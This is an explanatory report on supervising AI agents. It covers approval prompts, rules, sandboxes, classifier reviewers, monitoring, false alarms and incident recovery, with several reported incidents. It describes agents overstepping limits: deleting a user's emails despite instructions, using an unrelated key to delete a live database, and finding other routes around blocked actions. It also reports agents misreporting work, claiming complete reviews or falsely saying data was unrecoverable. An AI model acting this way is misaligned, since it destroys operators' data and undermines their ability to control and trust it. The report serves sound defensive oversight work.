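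Like other limits, rules take little time after set-up, provided that they settle whether an action can go ahead. Yan compared rules with two other arrangements in a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. The first group had to approve each action. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set its own rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. All three groups supervised the same 18 actions.

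| | Approve every action | Automated review with referral | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Out-of-bounds actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over approving every action, and it gave the weakest protection. Protection was weak mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-bounds actions they were shown. Only 15 out-of-bounds actions ran because of an "allow" rule. The clearest case was private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked every out-of-bounds action without stopping any necessary one, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

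Yan warns that the experiment does not show why people with their own rules approved more. The day was simulated, with nothing real at stake, and the four categories may have been too coarse for firm rules. "Never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. After the first round of recruitment, Yan added participants only to the group that set rules, although the results were similar without them. More specific rules might work better, such as allowing messages to known recipients but requiring approval for new ones.

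Experienced users often write rules that allow too much. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Such rules spare users many prompts, but they also let through the commands most able to cause damage.

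Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect habit or time pressure. This is a reason to be wary of a "don't ask again" button in the middle of a run, because the operator would be making a permanent decision when their attention is lowest.

An agent blocked by a deny rule may look for another route to the same goal. That is useful if the operator objected only to the route, but worrying if they objected to the goal itself. A rule against opening a password file should therefore also cover any other way of obtaining the password. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on without asking, and he could not tell whether it was still within the limits he had set. Rules suit recurring work in which certain actions are always or never acceptable.

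### Confining the agent

An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits which files an agent can change and which outside computers it can reach. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and has to ask for approval only when it needs something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The company stresses that a sandbox needs both kinds of limit, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the files it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to get around the network limits.

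A sandbox continues to work when nobody is paying attention. But somebody has to configure each new tool or connection, and every opening weakens the isolation. A sandbox also allows bad changes as well as good ones inside its boundary. One practitioner who spoke to Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Giving the agent a separate copy of that project would have prevented this.

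This method suits work on files, data and code, where the operator can inspect the result before moving it anywhere important. It is less useful for contacting people or spending money, though the operator can still reduce the damage by giving the agent a separate email account or a card with a low spending limit.

### Letting a classifier decide

In Claude Code, Anthropic's classifier reviews actions that simpler rules have not already allowed. Reading files and editing files within the project need no review. For most other actions, the classifier checks what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in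 a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

With an automated reviewer, the person spends almost no time approving actions. OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval under manual review, but the reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After the rejections, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At eight seconds a prompt, the person would spend about 24 seconds on those three cases, instead of about an hour and a half on all 720.

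The classifier still misses some unauthorised actions. Anthropic reported in March that its system let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of this kind. Because one test used real cases and the other synthetic ones, the figures don't show which company's system is better.

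In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Stricter settings would catch more of the actions that should be blocked. The first stage of Anthropic's system, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of them but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check removed most of those false alarms but increased the number of misses.

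In the August experiment, the testers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a working database, scored 7. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

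These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose the classifier may have had different habits or given the agent safer work. Some harm in the manual sessions may have come from actions that broad allow rules let run without a prompt. The grading depended on a model's judgment of what users had wanted.

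All the August figures come from a company evaluating its own product, which lets its agents run longer without stopping and which it was about to make the default for many customers. The experiment and the session data have different weaknesses, but in both the classifier does better than people typically do when clicking through approval prompts, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Neither compares the classifier with a person who carefully reviews a few important actions.

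### A hundred prompts a day

Suppose an agent produces 100 prompts each working day and one in 1,000 is dangerous (both invented figures). A dangerous prompt then arrives every ten working days on average. The table shows how often one would get through at the rates Anthropic measured.

| Who decides | Share of dangerous actions blocked | Average working days between misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10 |
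| A person, at the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 11 |
| A person, at the testers' overall rate | 13.6% | 12 |
| The classifier, at its rate in the March data | 83% | 59 |
| The classifier, at its rate in the August experiment | 89% | 91 |

Approving every action by hand delays the average miss by only about two days compared with requiring no approval. The person would catch one dangerous action roughly every 74 working days, which at 13 minutes a day is about 16 hours of clicking per catch. This could still be worthwhile if a miss would take 50 hours to repair, as in the severe example in the previous section, but the classifier catches more with far less human time. If Anthropic's false alarm rate applied, the classifier would also block about two safe actions a week, and the agent would usually find another way to do them.

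If only one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, all these intervals would be ten times as long. The comparison also counts every miss equally, although deleting a customer database does far more harm than deleting a scratch file.

### Saving approval for the actions that matter

Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on). In March it added that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure if the person sees few prompts and has time to read them, but manual review would achieve much less if the important request were the sixtieth of the day.

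Automated review is nevertheless becoming the norm. In August Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced that most of its other apps would follow within a week. OpenAI's *Auto-review* leaves one decision to the user, who must still approve each app that Codex operates on the computer.

An operator can combine the methods so that few actions need a person's approval. For example, the imaginary firm whose agent answers suppliers' questions about invoices could give the agent read-only access to the invoices and no access to the bank account. A deny rule could stop the agent from deleting mail. The agent could write drafts and send routine replies to addresses already on the supplier list without approval, while a clerk approves messages to new addresses and any that mention a change of bank details. If a classifier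 is available, it can review whatever the rules don't cover.

The remaining prompts should give the clerk something specific to check. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who inspected line-by-line changes to files were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts also state whether and how the user can reverse the action. For the clerk, a useful prompt would show the email's recipient and full text, with a note that nobody can recall it once it is sent.

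## Detecting unauthorised actions during and after a run

Rules, prompts and classifiers let some unauthorised actions through, and an operator can repair the damage only from those that somebody notices. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human check isn't a meaningful control if the person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the damage is done. Operators therefore have to decide which records to look at and when.

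### What each record shows

Many agents produce a trace, a running account of their steps that often includes screenshots and their stated reasons. The operator can follow the trace live or read a log afterwards, and can also look at what the agent changed, sent, spent and delivered.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live trace | A step as it happens, sometimes in time to stop it | Steps that go by too fast, or whose description doesn't match their effect |
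| Log | The order and time of the agent's actions | Anything the agent or its software didn't record |
| Changed files | Additions, edits and deletions | Files the agent only read or copied elsewhere |
| Sent messages | The recipients and the exact text | Messages from another account, or ones the agent deleted after sending |
| Bills | Purchases and paid services | Actions that cost nothing, and recent charges |
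| Final output | Whether the work is usable | What the agent did along the way |

A log is more trustworthy if the software around the agent writes it, because an agent's own account may be wrong. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) acknowledges that some of its data come from a record the coding agent kept itself, which nobody can check against a transcript. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the restaurant's web page showed only two.

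Agents also misreport their own checks. In their study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review. This happened in 68% of the test's runs. In 80% of the runs with skipped files, the agents either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Where possible, operators should check the service the agent acted on, such as the mail provider's sent folder, the shop's order page or the bank statement.

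### Correct results, unauthorised steps

A correct result can hide an unauthorised step, as in Emily's inbox. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives another example, in which an agent exports more patient records than a query requires.

Inspecting the steps one at a time may not reveal the problem either, because exporting a record is normal for such an agent. A study by He, Wang and Zhang tested this on simulated runs in which every step used legitimate system tools but the run as a whole drifted towards a goal such as copying data out or deleting logs. It used three AI models to score single steps on nine measures of suspicion. The best combination ranked a drifting step as more suspicious than a normal one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

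A model then compared whole runs with the assigned task, judging whether the agent had stayed within its role, pursued the right goal and relied on evidence it was entitled to use. A drifting run scored higher than a normal one at least 97% of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one ranks steps and the other ranks runs, and the simulated attacks strayed further from the task than many everyday oversteps do. But the large gap suggests that a person should read the agent's actions as a list beside the original instruction, instead of asking whether each action looks normal.

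### Whether a better trace helps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows a trace of its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could correct the agent. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 still ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

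The second study compared three summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist, though the checklist took the longest. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

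In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary trace with a version that linked the checklist to the full trace. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
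| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist saved participants some time but did not help them catch more wrong answers, and those who missed one felt more confident. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. With 12 participants, these differences are imprecise. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the checklist's benefit.

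### Shortcuts that developers take

Professional developers rarely watch their agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The researchers identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. The developers talked most about reviewing. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning during a run, and some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

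To get through the review, they relied on four shortcuts. Each leaves room for an unauthorised action:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, although the agent may have departed from it.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A test examines only what its author thought of, and it won't normally reveal that the agent also deleted a file or opened a private document.
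- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries of changes, some of which the agent had written.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

Tests can also miss problems in the code itself. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines cases in which agents' repairs passed the tests but left the code insecure.

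The Microsoft researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Asking the agent to fix a mistake adds work, since it may change other parts of the code and the developer then has to review everything again. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. Most of the 17 gave their agents small tasks, which the researchers think made live monitoring less necessary, so developers who delegate longer jobs may behave differently.

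### Confidence without detection

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made it fail the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

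Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, they saw the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps partly through practice, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the figures don't show that doubling the checking time would double the detection rate. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers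 and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

This experiment and the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concern wrong outputs, which people had a direct reason to look for. None of them tested unauthorised actions. Like a silent defect, an unauthorised action usually causes no failure or warning. A person who checks only the output may have even less chance of finding it.

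### A checking routine

Operators can check a run in four steps:

1. Before the run, write down what the agent may change, whom it may contact and how much it may spend.
2. Afterwards, list every effect that reached other people or that nobody can undo, using the services' own records.
3. Match each effect to something in the instruction, and investigate any that has no match, even if it looks harmless.
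4. Check a random sample of the remaining actions in the same way.

Writing down the agent's limits before a run gives the reviewer something to compare its actions with. Without them, a reviewer can easily decide afterwards that whatever the agent did was probably fine. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to assess which controls could have caught the errors in their failed runs. By that assessment, a written agreement on the task, fixed at the start, would have covered 67% of them. Nobody reran the tasks with the agreement in place to test this.

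Reviewers can check a run much faster if they look first at the actions that affected something outside the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the new account name and the misdirected message affected anything outside the agent. A reviewer who started with those two would have found the problem almost at once, without reading back through the turns of waiting at the end of the log.

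At the imaginary firm whose agent answers suppliers' questions about invoices, the clerk would first check the sent folder for recipients who aren't on the supplier list. The clerk would then check the trash, the mailbox's forwarding rules and the invoice system's change history. If a service records which files a connected app has opened, the clerk would check that list too, because reading a private file leaves no trace in the other records.

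Sampling is good for finding common problems. If the clerk checks 40 randomly chosen runs and finds nothing wrong, the firm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7% of runs contain a problem the clerk would recognise. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 clean runs. Because a sample can easily miss a rare but disastrous action, the clerk should check every payment and every message to a new address. The sample should also cover each kind of recurring task, since agents tend to overstep repeatedly on particular tasks.

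On long runs, an early check may be more useful than a late one. In half of the failed question-answering runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error occurred in roughly the first fifth of the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. An operator could check the agent's first few real actions and then leave it to work.

### Automated monitoring

Software can watch every action an agent takes, which no person has time to do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. The report recommends more robust monitoring when the stakes are high, when actions can't be reversed, and when the agent has a long memory or can freely choose its tools. It also warns that monitoring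 can cost about as much as running the agent.

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. They might send an alert when the agent writes to a new address, deletes more than ten files or runs for twice as long as usual. These rules are easy to run and understand, but they detect only problems that somebody anticipated. A second AI model can also read the record of the run and compare it with the instruction.

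This second reader could help because the record often already contains evidence of an error. In 72% of the failed runs studied by Wang and colleagues, the record contained evidence of the agent's mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The model that analysed the runs judged that an independent reviewer of this evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, more than any other control it considered, although nobody tested this either.

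Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had an agent from one provider review 20 pieces of work by an agent from another. The reviewer raised a material point in eight of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

Xu and Chen also found that the review could fail without anyone noticing. Their system had reported success when the reviewer received only part of the work, and had counted a review as complete when the reviewer's program exited with an error. A lack of alerts may therefore mean only that the monitor is broken. Operators can test for this by occasionally planting a harmless violation, such as a message to a spare address of their own that isn't on the approved list, and checking whether it triggers an alert.

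### Counting false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if unauthorised actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 1% of them unauthorised, and the monitor detects 90% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (all invented values).

- Two actions a day are unauthorised, and the monitor flags 1.8 of them on average.
- The other 198 actions produce 198 × 0.02 = 3.96 false alarms.
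- The operator receives about 5.8 alerts a day, of which 1.8 ÷ 5.76 = 31% are real.
- At four minutes per alert, reading them takes 23 minutes a day, and false alarms account for 16 of those minutes.

Even 2% matters here because it applies to almost a hundred times as many actions as the 90% does. Glancing at all 200 actions for eight seconds each, the pace of the participants in Yan's experiment, would take 27 minutes. This monitor therefore saves hardly any time, but it lets the operator spend four minutes on each suspicious action instead of eight seconds on every action.

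The table changes one value at a time.

| | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Minutes a day | Unauthorised actions flagged a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 5.8 | 31% | 23 | 1.8 |
| Monitor detects 99% | 5.9 | 33% | 24 | 2.0 |
| Monitor wrongly flags 0.4% | 2.6 | 69% | 10 | 1.8 |
| Only 0.1% of actions are unauthorised | 4.2 | 4% | 17 | 0.2 |

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the false alarm rate and barely on the detection rate. A false alarm rate of 0.4% is realistic for at least some monitors, since Anthropic's classifier achieved it in the March data. In the last row, the agent takes fewer unauthorised actions. The operator still spends 17 minutes a day on alerts, but only one in 23 is real, so the operator must read alerts for about an hour and a half to find each unauthorised action the monitor flags.

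### What happens to attention

Research on older kinds of automation gives reason to doubt the arithmetic's assumption that the operator reads the hundredth alert as carefully as the first. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. According to *Looks Fine to Me*, later researchers found that people monitor reliable automation less closely (complacency) and lose track of what a highly automated system is doing. People may also accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves (automation bias).

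People become complacent because the automation usually works. Frequent false alarms can also reduce attention, because people learn that most alerts aren't worth opening. The closest measurement for AI agents comes from permission prompts, which resemble alerts that are nearly always false. Anthropic's testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated.

A real failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that an AI system's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment with 36 people, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups were small, the tasks differed in difficulty, and participants who had already seen a visible failure did no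 better overall than those who hadn't. Still, the pattern suggests that a few uneventful alerts could undo the effect of a real one.

An operator who stops reading every alert may do better with a less sensitive monitor. If the operator in the original example opens only half of the alerts, chosen roughly at random, they catch 0.9 unauthorised actions a day in about 12 minutes. If a stricter threshold reduced the detection rate to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.4%, the monitor would produce 2.2 alerts a day, nearly two-thirds of them real. An operator who opened all of them would catch 1.4 unauthorised actions a day in about nine minutes.

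## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

When an operator notices an unauthorised action, the agent may still be running with all its access. The operator has to stop it, revoke its credentials, establish what it did, restore what it damaged, tell the people affected and change its permissions. The time this takes counts towards C in the formula for the net saving per task if somebody caught the action in time, and towards L if nobody did.

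### Six steps and their preparation

| Step | What takes the time | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | Reaching the computer or service that runs the agent | A stop control that works remotely, tested in advance |
| Withdraw credentials | Finding every key, password and connected account the agent could use | A list of them, and a separate credential for each agent |
| Establish what it did | Comparing the log with the services' own records | Logs stored where the agent can't change them |
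| Restore | Finding a good copy and redoing later work | Recent backups in a separate place |
| Tell those affected | Working out who they are and what they should do | A contact list outside the agent's reach |
| Change permissions | Deciding which limit would have prevented the action | A note of what each permission is for |

The stop control has to act on the software that runs the agent, because ending the program doesn't depend on the model. A message telling the agent to stop is another instruction to the model, which may misread it or not receive it until the current commands have finished. Operators should find out beforehand where the agent runs, since closing a browser window or phone app may leave it working on another computer.

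Stopping the agent doesn't withdraw its access. A scheduled task may start it again, and any key it has copied still works. An operator who can't reach the program should withdraw its credentials first. This may take only a minute if the agent has its own credential, which the operator can cancel in the settings of the mail or cloud service. If the agent shares a password with people or other software, changing the password locks them out too, so the operator may hesitate when they need to act quickly.

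Operators should save the logs before restarting anything, since some programs overwrite them. A log may be too long to read in full. Cohesity, which sells backup software, counts roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days in an agent's attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. At eight seconds an action, a person would need 39 hours to read them all. As in a routine check, operators can save time by starting with the actions that reached other people or that nobody can undo.

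The time needed to restore data depends mainly on the age of the latest good copy. That copy must predate the agent's first wrong change, which is hard to identify if the agent altered records instead of deleting them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a count of publicly reported cases by the security vendor Cyera, lists 23 incidents in which the damage wasn't immediately visible, such as agents presenting invented records as real data. Some database services can restore data to a chosen moment. The cloud hosting company Railway does this in a new database and leaves the damaged one untouched, but it keeps the necessary archive for only seven days, so an operator who notices the damage later than that needs another backup.

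Operators should tell the people affected before the investigation ends, because those people may be able to limit the damage themselves. If the imaginary firm's agent sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the supplier could warn its bank the same day.

Before restarting the agent, the operator should remove or narrow the permission it misused. Adding an instruction is faster, but the agent may have ignored an earlier one.

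### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it began deleting emails anyway. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program she ran on a Mac mini. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot, which shows the times of her messages.

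| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Previous weeks | The agent manages a test inbox well |
| Before 6:00 pm | Yue connects her real inbox, and the agent starts deleting |
| 6:00 pm | She asks the agent what it is doing |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" |
| Afterwards | She runs to the Mac mini and ends the agent's processes |

The agent lost Yue's instruction because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the emails it reads. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the earlier text (compaction), and the instruction dropped out. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue had come to trust the agent during the weeks she used it on the test inbox. But that inbox was small, so those weeks didn't show what compaction would do.

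Yue noticed the problem while it was happening but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she killed every process on the computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". All of Yue's messages contained other words. If the readers are right, testing the command beforehand could have spared her the run to the computer. She might also have been able to use her phone to revoke the agent's access in the mail account's settings.

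Repairing the damage was probably easier than stopping the agent, because at least one of its commands moved messages to the trash, where mail services usually keep them for a while. Afterwards, the agent saved Yue's request as a permanent rule in a memory file that survives compaction. This makes the agent less likely to lose the rule, but it is still an instruction the agent could break. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions.

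### PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the company's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as Friday 24 April 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes what led to the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a mismatched credential. It searched for another key and found one in an unrelated file that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. The agent used this key to delete the storage volume that held the live database, apparently to fix the mismatch.

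| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume in nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts the chief executive of Railway, which hosts the database |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental customers arrive to collect cars, and the businesses have no record of them |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
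| 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

Crane and Railway agree that the data was restored. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement Crane posted about three days after the deletion. He didn't say in it whether anything was missing, so the evidence of a complete recovery comes from Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes on Railway's behalf that the customer was running again "with all their data". Reports of lasting gaps, such as The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, describe the situation before the recovery.

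By Crane's account, he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports the 30 hours as the length of an outage. By the time Crane wrote, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers could work again, but without any of the bookings made since that backup. The disruption therefore lasted longer than 30 hours, though the system wasn't down for all of that time.

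Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe still billed them, and he expected fixing this to take weeks. The recovery presumably shortened this work, but it came too late for the customers who arrived on Saturday.

PocketOS couldn't have counted on Railway's help. Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. But in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that this kind of deletion was immediate and permanent. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data inside a database that still existed asked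 for the same help that PocketOS had received, and was told that this was a very different situation.

### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He says Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, yet its agent broke both Cursor's own rules and those PocketOS had written for the project. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse. Its API, the interface other programs use to send it commands, deleted a live volume without requiring confirmation. Railway also stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the key for managing web addresses could also delete databases. Crane says he had no warning that the key could do this and would never have stored it if he had known.

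Abdelwahab defends the API's behaviour by saying that customers' automated scripts rely on it to carry out any request that comes with a valid key. He says Railway offered narrower keys, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the process of creating a key didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

Crane says customers couldn't restrict Railway's keys, but Abdelwahab lists keys limited to one project or one environment. The only option Abdelwahab describes with finer permissions is a login system for outside apps, so Crane seems to be right that he couldn't have created an ordinary key that could only manage web addresses.

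Railway's users disagreed too. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one reply said customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Another called the reach of Railway's keys "pretty dangerous". When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Nobody claims that PocketOS authorised the deletion, but it would not have happened without weaknesses on several sides. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and the company has since extended this delay to the API, which is good evidence that its design contributed. PocketOS kept a powerful key where the agent could read it and had no recent backup that it could restore itself. The division of blame may matter in court, and Crane says he has contacted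 lawyers. An operator who wants to avoid the same loss can directly fix only the kinds of weakness PocketOS had, in how it stores keys and keeps backups.

### Asking the agent why

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the answer as a confession. The agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Yue's agent told her that she was right to be upset and that it wouldn't happen again.

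Such answers are weak evidence of why an agent acted. A language model writes the explanation afterwards, mostly from the text of the conversation, and has no reliable record of what produced the action. A question that implies wrongdoing also makes the model likely to apologize, whether or not the reasons it gives are correct. The PocketOS agent may have guessed, but its confession doesn't establish that it did.

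A wrong answer from an agent can also slow the repair. After Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, it claimed that nobody could restore the earlier version. According to the security vendor WitnessAI, this claim was false and delayed the recovery. An operator can still use an agent's answer as a list of things to check. In the PocketOS case, the command sent to Railway is much stronger evidence than the agent's answer, because Crane and Railway published the same command.

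### Stopping a runaway bill

An agent can also cause a large loss through thousands of small actions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from a report on AI risk by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted live business transactions.

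Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a post for a company that runs its own agents, gives a more detailed, second-hand account. The agent investigated irregularities in the accounts for a global financial-services provider. When a tool failed on a corrupted record, the agent kept trying to correct it instead of stopping. It could write to the billing databases as well as read them, which Churchill considers more access than the job required.

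The figures imply that the agent spent at least $830 a minute, at roughly $3.30 a call. An operator who received an alert immediately and stopped the agent ten minutes later would still have lost about $8,300. A $500 cap that blocked further calls would have stopped it after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds.

Alerts are still useful for problems that a cap doesn't cover. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) advises companies to watch for sudden changes in how much text a model processes and for illogical sequences of tool use, such as opening a database then immediately contacting an outside service.

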